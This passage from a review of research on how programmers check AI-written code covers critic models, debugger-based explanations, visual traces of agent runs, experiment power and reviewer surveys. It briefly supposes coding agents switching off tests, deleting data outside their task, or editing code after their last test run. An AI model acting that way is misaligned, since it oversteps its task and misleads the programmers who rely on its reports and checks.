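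A model can also point out bugs directly. An early study of this was OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). At the time, OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors, who had to recognise bad answers for the training to work. The researchers therefore trained a second model, CriticGPT, to help the contractors. Given a question and ChatGPT's answer, CriticGPT quoted parts of the code and commented on what was wrong with each.

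To get code with known errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their ratings, and the researchers trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. When the trained critic reviewed code, it generated 28 critiques, and the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each comment was chosen. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which found more real bugs but also contained more invented ones.

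For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python wrote their own critiques. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per example. In a third condition, they started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but rarely added any. Other contractors, who didn't know where the critiques came from, rated whether each critique missed a serious problem or included an invented or trivial one.

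| Critique by | Serious problems found | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| Critic alone | More | Most |
| People with the critic | About as many as the critic alone | Between the other two |

This comparison used errors that ChatGPT had made on its own and that an earlier contractor had noticed. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than people did, as did ordinary ChatGPT. But CriticGPT had trained on bugs of this kind, and the contractors' reviews were short and sometimes worse because the contractor didn't know a library. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that some people could surely outperform the models.

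The paper's best-known figure, 63%, is how often raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to one written by a person, not how often CriticGPT found bugs. In 60% of cases, raters preferred critiques people wrote with CriticGPT's help to critiques people wrote alone. Raters took style and brevity into account, and they often disagreed about which critique was better overall. Whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug is a better measure of detection, and raters agreed about it more.

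Neither measure shows whether a programmer would make the right decision after reading the critique. McAleese and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment in the paper's appendix. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the better of two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, without running any code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them choose. The researchers suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic to find. The experiment used an early critic without the search over 28 critiques, but it is the part of the study closest to real validation.

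In one of the paper's examples, the /safedir task that HiLDe's users also struggled with, a programmer would have to accept CriticGPT's warning, reject part of its suggested fix and ignore another comment. CriticGPT correctly warned that checking the start of the absolute path doesn't stop attacks through symbolic links or folders with similar names. But its suggested fix, comparing the folders with Python's `commonpath`, stops only the attack through similar names, because that function doesn't follow links. CriticGPT also criticized the code for being able to open files only for reading, though the task hadn't asked for anything else.

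### AI reviews in the hands of developers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) later had 29 developers review code under three conditions: with no AI review, with a review from ChatGPT, and with an ideal review that identified all the important issues, as a future tool might. With ChatGPT's review, developers reported significantly more low-severity issues, the only significant difference the study found in the issues reported. Neither kind of review changed their confidence. According to a summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI reviews redirected reviewers' attention without saving time or helping them find more serious issues.

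Newer controlled experiments with people are scarce. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) suggests people and models could complement each other. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' comments on the same changes, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. The researchers plan to test human and AI reviewers together. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers often worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They had useful strategies for the other severe problems with AI reviews, but not for this one.

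### Explanations based on debugger runs

An explanation may be easier to judge if it includes evidence from running the code. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AutoSD, a tool that repairs bugs and explains its repairs. AutoSD starts with a faulty function and a failing test. A language model writes a hypothesis about the cause, predicts what should happen if the hypothesis is right, and proposes an experiment. A debugger runs the experiment, for example by stopping at a certain line and printing a value. The model then assesses whether the result supports the hypothesis. After up to three rounds, it writes a patch (a change meant to fix the bug), and the record of the rounds becomes the explanation.

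In one example, the patch converted a piece of text to lower case. This change might seem arbitrary without the record, which showed that the program had failed because it received "Chunked" with a capital letter.

The study had 20 participants: eight undergraduates, six graduate students and six professional developers. Each judged six patches, three with an explanation and three without. Four of the six patches were correct. Even the two wrong ones made the originally failing test pass, so participants couldn't rely on that test. They could answer that a patch was correct or wrong, or that they were unsure. The study used 12 bugs in total, six made by altering HumanEval solutions and six from real Python projects.

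| Effect of the explanation on accuracy | Altered programs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 2 | 5 |
| Lower | 1 | 1 |
| No change | 3 | 0 |

Time did not differ significantly for any bug, although participants with explanations had more to read. Kang and colleagues emphasise the improvement on five of the six real bugs. However, only about five people judged each bug in each condition, so one person could change the accuracy for a bug by 20 points. If explanations made no difference and each bug were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Across all nine bugs with any change, the split was seven to two, and one at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time. The results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the explanations improved decisions.

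The two bugs with lower accuracy showed opposite problems. For one, an altered program, the participants who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. For the other, a real bug, the patch was correct, but participants became more cautious after reading the explanation and wanted more information.

A poor explanation could also help. For another real bug, AutoSD proposed stopping the program at lines that never ran, and then suggested that the test was at fault. Its explanation had little to do with the patch it wrote, which was wrong. Only 16% of participants found this explanation helpful, yet those who saw it judged the patch more accurately than those who didn't, possibly because it showed how weak the basis for the patch was. The explanation may have prevented over-reliance, which its helpfulness ratings didn't reflect.

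Students liked the explanations more than professionals did. More than half of the 14 students were satisfied with AutoSD, compared with one of the six professionals. The professionals found the explanations wordy and wanted them to refer to the program's specification. Over 90% of the students said that seeing the results of real runs increased their trust. That trust had some basis, because when the researchers let the language model invent the debugger's output, the share of attempts that produced a patch passing all the tests fell from 73% to 63%.

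### When a fallible aid still helps

As with security warnings, bug reports can be worth checking even if many are wrong, but the inequality in the first section needs an extra term for the harm done by believing a false one. Let r be the chance that a comment describes a real bug the programmer would otherwise miss, and a the chance that the programmer then recognises the bug. Let f be the chance that the comment is false, and m the chance that the programmer believes it anyway. Missing a real bug costs L, acting on a false comment costs H, and checking the comment costs v. The comment is worth reading if

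r × a × L > v + f × m × H.

Suppose r is 0.2, f is 0.5, and programmers lose 30 minutes to each missed bug and 10 to each needless repair. If programmers judged comments as well as Kaufman's participants judged assertions, a would be 0.74 and m would be 0.51. The second row shows what might happen if each comment came with evidence that made it easier to check.

| | a | m | Time to check | Benefit | Total cost |
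|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment alone | 0.74 | 0.51 | 2 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| Comment with evidence | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 minute | 5.4 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

All the numbers except the two rates are invented, but they show that the same model could be slightly harmful or clearly useful depending on how it presents its findings. The calculation leaves out the risk that programmers will stop looking for other problems, as they may with highlights and security warnings.

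The most useful evidence for judging an assertion would probably be an input for which the code's output fails it. A tool could find one by running the code and the assertion on many inputs. In the first example, it could report that the function returns [1] for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], and that the assertion rejects this result. The programmer would only have to decide whether [1] is right, which is easier than finding the flaw in the assertion. To reveal that an assertion is incomplete, the tool could show a wrong result that the assertion accepts, such as the empty list. Like TiCoder, this approach depends on the programmer knowing the right answer.

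For a bug report, the equivalent is a reproduction, which is an input with the output it produces. Recent models often supply one. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were often wrong. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included either a reproduction or a command the reviewer had run, with its result. The code editor should run the example itself, instead of copying the output from the review, to make sure the output is real.

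A reproduction shows what the code does, but not whether that behavior violates the request. The Claude models rejected 27 correct patches. Only one of these reviews clearly reported a defect that didn't occur, while 18 reported a real defect that was also present in the project's official fix. Programmers would therefore also need to see which requirement the output violates. Professionals in the AutoSD study similarly wanted explanations that referred to the specification.

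Programmers should see a model reviewer's findings as well as its verdict. In one setting, the smallest model accepted 28 wrong patches but described the defect in 16 of those reviews. Showing only a green tick in those 16 cases would hide a bug that the model had already found. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise found that models may reject correct code or accept faulty code, and that their explanations may not support their decisions.

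## Visual records of what a coding agent did

When an agent edits several files and runs its own commands, the programmer can inspect both the final change, usually shown as a diff (a list of the lines added and removed), and the sequence of steps that produced it. That sequence can be very long. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites a study in which runs averaged between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent.

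An agent's final code change doesn't show much of what the agent did, such as running a command that deleted data elsewhere or editing the code after its last test run. But a programmer can check whether a function adds up charges correctly by reading or running it, without knowing how the agent arrived at it.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents about what they inspect. Most reviewed the run after it finished, while others followed individual steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. The users doubted the summaries agents write about their own work and preferred records of the agent's observable actions.

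### How VibeTrace turns a log into a diagram

After these interviews, the team built VibeTrace, which extends a coding agent called OpenCode. VibeTrace records each action with its output, its time, and the state before and after. It sorts the actions into 12 types, such as reading a file, searching, writing code, asking the user a question, running a command, or handing work to a second agent.

Each subtask gets a card with a flow diagram that runs from the request to the outcome. Each node is an action. An icon shows the action's type, a larger node means the action took longer, and the node's opacity shows how many tokens the action used. Failed actions are red. Hovering over a node shows its inputs and outputs, and clicking it opens the matching place in the conversation. The user can also go back to an earlier step, add an instruction and let the agent continue from there. The new attempt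 appears as a branch beside the old one.

In one example, a user asked the agent to compare two ways of adding interface elements to a chat application and present the findings as a web page. The diagram split into two branches, and the second contained three red nodes. The first red node marked a web search that failed because of a limit on requests, but this did no harm because later searches worked. The other two marked serious failures. The agent had no tool for writing files, so it tried to save its notes with a single command containing the whole text, but the command was too long. It then called the missing tool anyway and never produced the page. The colour showed the user where to look, but he had to open the nodes to see what had gone wrong, and he learned the underlying cause from the agent's closing summary.

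### The experiment with recorded runs

Yan and colleagues tested VibeTrace's diagram with 20 people who had used coding agents. They took excerpts from 10 real runs and wrote one multiple-choice question about each, on what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Each participant answered five questions with the diagram and five with OpenCode's ordinary terminal log. The questionnaire had two versions with the formats swapped, so each run appeared in both formats.

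| | Terminal log | VibeTrace | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.0% | 95.0% | < 0.01 |
| Time per question | 99.7 seconds | 44.0 seconds | < 0.001 |

With 100 answers per format, this means 24 mistakes with the log and 5 with the diagram. The result for time is even clearer than the averages suggest. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 20 participants' differences from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks of those that favour one format. If all 20 favour the same format, the sum is 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. By chance it would average 105, with a standard deviation of 26.8, so

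z = (210 − 105) / 26.8 = 3.92.

The paper reports this value, which is the highest possible with 20 people, so every participant must have been faster on average with VibeTrace.

The size of the gain depends on the questions, though. VibeTrace's developers wrote them, and a red node in the diagram nearly gives the answer to a question about where a run failed. The paper doesn't report results separately for the three types of question, so the diagram may have helped much more with finding errors than with explaining them. Participants were also given the questions, whereas a programmer validating an agent's work has to think of them first. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people most often went wrong at that step.

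### Understanding a run and judging its code

An error in a run is not the same as an error in the resulting code, and either can occur without the other, as these invented cases show:

| | Acceptable code | Unacceptable code |
|---|---|---|
| A step failed | The agent mistypes a command, notices and corrects it | The agent can't reach the database and leaves the feature half finished |
| No step failed | The agent does what the programmer wanted | The agent forgets refunds in a billing function, and its tests don't include any |

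Someone deciding whether to accept the code has to tell the columns apart, but red nodes only help with telling the two rows apart. The billing function has a silent defect, but the diagram would show no failure because the agent wrote the file successfully and its tests passed. A programmer might still find a clue by opening the test step and noticing that no input was a refund, but this requires the same insight as reading the tests without a diagram.

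Another VibeTrace user had asked for a web application that suggests meals, and found that the agent had chosen the wrong visual style without consulting him. He judged the result by his own preferences, which no record of the run could contain, but the diagram helped him repair it. He returned to the point just before the agent started building, kept the earlier discussion about features, and told the agent to settle the design with him first.

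This user was one of eight experts who tried the complete tool on two programming tasks and then on their own work. The experts had to decide whether the agent had made errors and whether to intervene, but the researchers didn't score these decisions or compare VibeTrace with anything else. They measured usability (85.9 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire) and how long people spent in each part of the window. Six of the eight spent most of their time in the diagram.

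Yan and colleagues also report that their agent solved 68% of programming problems when it reused lessons from earlier runs, up from 65%. No people took part in this test, so it doesn't show that people judged code better either. The benchmark's software checked whether each earlier solution was right, and the researchers turned the results into standard feedback messages.

### A second comparison with raw logs

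AgentStepper, by Hutter and Pradel, is a debugger for people who build coding agents. It shows a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent program and the language model and the other between the agent program and its tools. A language model summarises each message in a sentence, and AgentStepper saves a copy of the code after every action so that the user can see what changed at each step.

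In a between-subjects study of twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates, half used AgentStepper and half read the raw logs in an ordinary code editor. The first task covered a run in which an agent tried to add income tracking to a personal finance program and got stuck repeating the same edit. Participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about the run, such as which packages the agent had installed. The median scores, 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the logs, did not clearly differ.

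VibeTrace's much larger gain may be partly due to its shorter, more focused questions. Someone who wants to know which packages an agent installed can search a log file for the installation command, so a diagram helps less.

The other two tasks were to find the bug in the agent program that had made a run fail. One participant dropped out of this comparison because they already knew the agents. In each task, three of the five people using AgentStepper found the bug, compared with one of the six using the logs. Hutter and Pradel call the difference significant for both tasks, but the published counts don't support this, because Fisher's test gives p = 0.24 for each. Combining the tasks (6 of 10 against 2 of 12) gives p = 0.07, but this counts most participants twice. Frustration averaged 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper and 5.4 with the logs, although the difference was significant in only one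 of the three tasks.

In one of the bugs, the agent called a tool to edit a file, and the tool reported success without making the edit. This was hard to notice in the logs, but AgentStepper's copies of the code showed that nothing had changed. A programmer validating an agent's work could benefit from the same check, but the study's participants were looking for faults in the agent program and didn't judge any code that an agent had written for them.

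### Rasoi's maps of structural changes

Rasoi (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the final change instead of the agent's steps, but at a higher level than a diff. It is designed for changes that work as requested but also alter the program's structure, for instance by duplicating logic or removing a feature the developer wanted to keep.

After each change the agent makes, Rasoi displays a map of the program's main parts and the connections between them. It colours whatever the agent has added, modified or removed since the previous map. The user can start with an overview of the system and the outside services it uses, then move down to its larger parts and the components inside them.

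Sahni and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to add a confirmation email for customers who submit a catering request through her web form. She would expect the map to show changes in the parts that handle submissions and notifications. If the payment component is also coloured, she has a reason to inspect it before keeping the change. Rasoi therefore relies on the developer having some idea of which parts of the code the change should affect.

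Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects, which ranged from a portfolio website to a physics simulation. The researchers asked them about it every day, interviewed them at the end and gave them a short questionnaire. The evaluation was mainly qualitative and had no comparison condition. Several developers reported discoveries that would matter for accepting a change:

- One had asked for an Android program to become "more robust". The map showed a removed element, which turned out to be a sound that warned users.
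- Another had asked the agent to split a website's code into modules, but the map showed no new parts. When he ran the code, it was broken.
- A third was extending a system for evaluating AI models and found that the agent hadn't updated the evaluation scripts.

These cases suggest that a map can expose missing or excessive changes, but they don't show that it does so better than other methods. A diff would also have listed the deleted lines for the warning sound, and running the website showed that it was broken. Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate Rasoi's value from that of file-by-file diffs, written summaries or maps that don't compare versions.

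In the questionnaire, 10 of the 12 developers agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their understanding of the program, but only two agreed that it increased their trust in the agent. The researchers see this as a good sign because they wanted to support developers' judgement, not increase their trust in the agent. However, the researchers did not check whether developers were right when they decided that a change was safe to keep, and people can be confident and wrong, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

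Another weakness is that the coding agent draws the maps, following instructions that developers copy into its settings. If it misreads the program or leaves out a connection, the map may hide the change that the developer needs to see. A validator runs on each map before anyone views it, but the paper doesn't report how accurately the maps matched the code. To keep the maps readable, Rasoi also shows only the main parts and connections, so a billing component would appear as modified whether or not the agent had handled refunds correctly.

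### Do these records improve acceptance decisions?

*Answering Developer Questions with Annotated Agent-Discovered Program Traces* (2025) describes Trailblazer, a tool in which an agent investigates how a program behaves when it runs and answers a developer's question with summaries, guided tours and walkthroughs that the developer can replay. Sahni and colleagues point out that it explains one fixed version of the program, not what an agent has changed. Trailblazer is closer to LEAP, which shows runtime values line by line, than to VibeTrace, though it follows behaviour across a whole codebase. Better answers to questions about a program's behaviour could help a programmer judge a suggestion, but answering them is a different task from deciding whether to accept the suggestion.

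None of the evaluations of VibeTrace, AgentStepper or Rasoi establishes that people make better decisions about whether to accept code changes. The VibeTrace and AgentStepper evaluations used questions with known answers, but the questions were about the run or the agent program. Rasoi's users decided whether to keep real changes, but no one knew which decisions were correct. There is good evidence that VibeTrace helps people answer questions about a run faster and more accurately, but the evidence for Rasoi is only developers' own reports that they understood their programs better.

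Better understanding doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of a web-browsing agent, people with a more structured record spotted wrong answers sooner but accepted just as many.

To test acceptance directly, researchers could give programmers finished changes, some correct and some wrong, and ask whether they would keep each one. One group would see only the diff, another the diff and the ordinary log, and a third the diff and a visual trace. Some defects should leave a sign in the run, such as a test that the agent switched off, and others should leave none, such as missing refund handling. A trace would probably help programmers catch the first kind, but a trace that shows no errors might even make them more willing to accept code with the second.

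## How far laboratory results carry over to everyday programming

Most experiments with validation aids differed from everyday programming in several ways. The table compares six experiments in which people judged or repaired code, or judged an assertion about it.

| Aid | Participants | Code | Time per task | Model | Wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live values (LEAP) | 17, mostly students | Short Python programs | 10-minute limit | Copilot, text-davinci-003 | 8 of 10 |
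| Questions about tests (TiCoder) | 15, nine from academia | Python functions | 15-minute limit | GPT-3.5-turbo | 4 of 5 |
| Highlighted tokens | 30 employees of a technology company | Python functions | 10-minute limit | Codex | 3 of 3 |
| Security alternatives (HiLDe) | 18, mostly students | Short Python and C programs | 15-minute limit | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Varied, in tasks that invite insecure code |
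| Pre-merge checks | 36, aged 19 to 35 | Python functions | 6 to 10 minutes on average for silent defects | A coding agent, with starting code from the researchers | 4 of 6 |
| Model-written assertions | 86, two thirds professionals | Python functions | About 2 minutes on average | Older OpenAI models | About half |

OpenAI has since replaced text-davinci-003, Codex and GPT-3.5-turbo with much more capable models. The errors were also not a natural sample, because the researchers planted them in the experiment with pre-merge checks and, in the other experiments, picked suggestions or tasks in which a model had made many errors.

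A few studies were more realistic in some respects. Developers tried DeepVulGuard and Rasoi on their own projects, but those studies had no control group. The Aporia experiment made a controlled comparison using a whole web application and a 2026 model, but participants didn't have to accept or reject the code.

It's hard to tell whether these conditions make the aids look better or worse than they would in ordinary work. There is some evidence about the length and complexity of the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Experiments with ten-line functions may therefore understate over-reliance, and an aid would have more errors to prevent in larger programs.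 However, some aids, such as live values, are also harder to use in larger programs.

Better models make fewer simple mistakes, so a validation tool has fewer to catch. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to see, and a tool that helped people notice a crash or an extra zero may not help them notice a misread requirement.

People in a laboratory also do not have to answer for the code they accept, so they may check it less than they would at work. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), software practitioners describe putting extra work into checking AI output because they are responsible for it, and one reads it line by line for this reason. On the other hand, people in a laboratory have no other work waiting, which may lead them to check more. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate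 AI-Generated Code?* that deadlines and rising expectations may push professionals towards less attentive checking. They plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals about this but have no findings yet.

### What a small experiment can detect

The power of an experiment is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if the aid has an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the effect.

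Suppose that 33% of people fail to validate a suggestion correctly without an aid and 10% fail with it. For two separate groups, the usual approximation is

people per group = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 coming from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the formula gives

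7.84 × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.23² = 46.1,

or about 50 people per group. Fisher's exact test needs somewhat more. The number rises quickly as the effect gets smaller:

| Failed validations without the aid | With the aid | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5% | 27 |
| 33% | 10% | 47 |
| 33% | 20% | 177 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |

The LEAP experiment found no significant difference in failed validations, but its groups had only eight and nine people. If the true failure rates were 10% and 33%, Fisher's test would detect this large and useful difference in groups of that size only about 8% of the time.

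A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that an aid is useless, because the data may be just as compatible with a large effect as with none, as the test results in the highlighting experiment were. To show that an aid makes almost no difference, researchers would need a narrow range of plausible effects around zero. With failure rates of about 33% and one decision per person, a range of three percentage points either way would take roughly 1,900 people per group.

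Small experiments can also exaggerate the effects they detect. With eight people in one group and nine in the other, the failure rates must differ by more than 50 percentage points to be significant under Fisher's test. If the true difference is 23 points, every significant result will be at least twice the true difference. TiCoder's rise from 40% to 84% correct judgements may be inflated in this way, although the evidence that it helped is fairly good.

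Researchers can learn more from a small group by comparing each participant's results across conditions or by collecting many decisions from each person. But an experiment also needs enough different tasks, since the share of participants who repaired each of the silent defects ranged from one in twelve to nine in twelve. Adding participants makes the results more precise only for the tasks tested.

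### The cost of catching a rare error

An aid that takes a little time on each suggestion can be a bargain in the laboratory and too expensive at work. The cost of each additional error caught is

cost = added minutes per suggestion / (error rate × gain in detection).

The error rate is the share of suggestions that are wrong, and the gain in detection is how much the aid raises the share of wrong suggestions that people catch. Suppose an aid adds one minute per suggestion and raises the share caught from 40% to 70%, a gain of 30 percentage points.

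| Suggestions that are wrong | Extra errors caught per 100 suggestions | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 7 minutes |
| 20% | 6 | 17 minutes |
| 5% | 1.5 | 67 minutes |
| 1% | 0.3 | 333 minutes |

Catching the error is worthwhile if the loss from missing it would exceed the figure in the last column. This is the inequality from the first section, rearranged and applied to the aid instead of the check. At a 5% error rate, the invented aid would be worth using for code that handles payments but probably not for a script that someone will run once and delete.

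In the HiLDe experiment, participants took about two minutes longer per task with HiLDe and left 22 fewer vulnerabilities across 36 tasks, which works out to a little over three extra minutes per vulnerability avoided. That is very little time, but all the tasks invited insecure code. If only one in 20 did and programmers spent the same two extra minutes on all the others, avoiding each vulnerability would take about 65 minutes. The real figure may be lower, because HiLDe would presumably highlight less in harmless code and so slow people down less.

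An aid that saved time in the laboratory may slow programmers down in everyday work. Answering TiCoder's two questions did not noticeably lengthen the task when people had to choose among several suggestions, most of them wrong. But a programmer with a single suggestion that is probably right might otherwise accept it within seconds, in which case the questions would delay them.

The formula assumes that the gain in detection stays the same as errors become rarer, but that may not hold if people also check less. If p in the inequality falls from 50% to 5%, a check that was worth ten minutes is worth only one, and skipping it becomes reasonable. After a long run of good suggestions, people may also stop looking for errors out of habit, as one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees did.

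This could reduce an aid's benefit or increase it. If programmers stop looking at the aid as well, the gain might shrink from 30 points to 15, and the time required at a 5% error rate would double to more than two hours. If they stop checking on their own but still react to a highlight or a warning, the aid might make a larger difference than in the laboratory, where everyone was already suspicious. None of the experiments in the table compared the same aid at a high and a low error rate.

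### Felt effort and measured effort

Several experiments reported that an aid lowered workload, but they relied on participants' own ratings. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with a more direct measure. Its 20 student participants read Java code of about 30, 45 or 70 lines, half the time with the Gemini chatbot available on a second screen. They then answered four questions about the code without the chatbot.

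While participants read and answered questions, a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button in response. Someone concentrating hard on the code has less attention to spare and reacts more slowly. Researchers have long used this method to measure how much a task distracts drivers.

| | With the chatbot | Without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time overall | 11.2% slower | – | < 0.001 |
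| Reaction time while reading | 12.7% slower | – | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time during the questions | 6.9% slower | – | 0.007 |
| NASA-TLX | No significant difference | – | 0.180 |
| Correct answers (out of 4) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 0.982 |

Participants thus seemed to work harder with the chatbot without reporting it. Their reactions were slower even after White and colleagues removed the periods spent typing prompts, and remained slower during the questions, when nobody had the chatbot. White and colleagues suspect that these participants had understood the code less well while reading it, and so needed more effort to answer questions about it.

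The title goes further than the results, though. Participants did not rate the work as significantly easier or harder with the chatbot. The contrast between the reaction times and the workload ratings may also be partly due to how sensitive each measure is. The researchers had 8,048 reaction times, enough to detect a change of about 6% even with 20 people, but only one questionnaire per task. White and colleagues warn that the similar quiz scores are not evidence that there was no benefit. The same caution applies to the workload ratings, which may have missed a moderate increase.

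The extra effort may have been useful, because some participants compared the chatbot's explanations with their own reading of the code. But about a quarter relied on the explanations instead of reading the code. The reaction times don't distinguish useful checking from the effort of switching between two screens.

The study tested a general chatbot, not a validation aid, so it doesn't show that the workload ratings for LEAP or TiCoder were wrong. TiCoder's ratings have a separate weakness because Fakhoury and colleagues counted lack of confidence as workload, so a participant who became wrongly confident would have received a lower workload score. This had little influence on the result, since confidence accounts for only about 2 of the 17 points between the plain assistant and the pass/fail version.

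Effort is harder to measure in everyday work because laboratory equipment such as a vibrating motor is impractical to wear all day. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) had 21 developers at the software company SAP wear a sensor wristband for four days and record their tasks, their use of AI and how demanding each task felt. Perceived load was related to both AI use and the kind of task, but heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature added little information. Because the developers chose when to use AI, the study can't show whether AI changed the load or they turned to it for particular kinds of work.

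### Fatigue and attention

A laboratory task usually ends before people get tired of checking AI suggestions. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers at two points in time, describes a shift from writing code to supervising it. If checking takes up much of the day, a tool that helps with it has to remain useful after several hours.

In *When Help Hurts* (2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues studied how this burden builds up. According to a review on the website CHI 2026 map, 60 people did three Python tasks under four conditions: suggestions in the editor, a chat window, structured prompts and no AI. The AI conditions used the same model, so differences between them came from the interface. AI assistance lowered workload, sped up the work and improved correctness.

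The researchers also calculated a "verification load" from how often people's code failed, how long they took to compile it for the first time, how much they rewrote, how often they paused and how often they switched activities. This load partly accounted for increases in stress and fatigue from task to task. AI can therefore make a task easier overall while adding work that wears people down. The review gives the direction of these results but not their size.

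The link between checking and fatigue is less certain than the comparison of interfaces. The researchers controlled which interface people used, but not how much verification load they had. A difficult task or a poor suggestion could cause both more failures and more stress, and tired people may also pause more. Most of the experiment took place in one session, with a small follow-up the next day, so it can't show what happens after weeks of use. An index based on editor logs could still be useful in a field study because it doesn't interrupt participants.

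In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a way to measure whether people pay attention to suggestions. Their tool, Clover, suggests one line of Java at a time and occasionally suggests a wrong one deliberately. For example, a student who needs `count++` to increase a counter might see `count--`. Accepting the wrong line counts as failing an "attention check". The students did not know about the checks while they worked.

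The analysis covered 55 first-year students, who had an hour for one problem. On average, they ignored 36 suggestions and accepted 18. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key also tended to fail a larger share of attention checks (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the students identically).

Frequent accepters may fail more checks because they accept more suggestions of every kind, so much of the correlation may not reflect carelessness. Suppose one student accepts 60% of the good suggestions and 30% of the planted bad ones, and another accepts 20% and 10%. The first student fails three times as many checks, but both accept good suggestions at twice the rate of bad ones. To measure judgement, the researchers would have to compare how often each student accepted good and bad suggestions.

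Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and just short of significance with 55 students. Hutchison and colleagues say in their discussion that longer looking was also associated with slightly better final code, but this contradicts the negative correlation they report with tests passed (−0.17). Students who failed more checks did not do much worse on the task (also −0.17), perhaps because they could still repair a bad line later. Time spent looking at a suggestion is therefore a poor measure of whether the decision was right. Planted errors are more informative because researchers know the right decision in advance.

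### The evidence that reviewers say they want

On many software projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and someone else reviews it before it becomes part of the shared program. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they review pull requests written by people and by AI. More than three quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The answers are self-reports, and nobody checked them against actual reviews.

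| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually what convinces me | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases myself is usually what convinces me | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If I can't resolve a doubt in time, I block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If I can't resolve a doubt in time, I approve the change and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| I run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
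| I rewrite part of complicated logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Reviewers say they look at tests more often when AI wrote the code, but are less willing to treat them as sufficient. Some explained that AI-written tests can be shallow or miss the risky behaviour. Of the 158 who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, and 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't.

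These answers suggest that programmers would benefit more from aids for working through a critical case, such as live values or an input that reproduces a bug, than from a green tick. They also suggest that programmers need help seeing whether a change fits the rest of the project, which the experiments with small functions barely addressed. Blocking every change until all doubt is gone will also block some correct changes.

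Developers' stated caution may not match their behavior. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, labelling a revision as written by AI or by a person had no statistically supported effect on whether developers accepted it. Real AI-written pull requests may also differ from human ones in size and quality, so the survey and the experiment don't directly conflict. But the survey shows only which evidence reviewers value, not whether that evidence makes their decisions more accurate.

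### A field experiment

A better test would take place in developers' ordinary work, where random assignment has been used before. IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes how the research organisation METR randomly split developers' tasks in 2025 into those where they could use AI and those where they couldn't. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed otherwise, and this mismatch is a good reason to measure time instead of asking developers about it.

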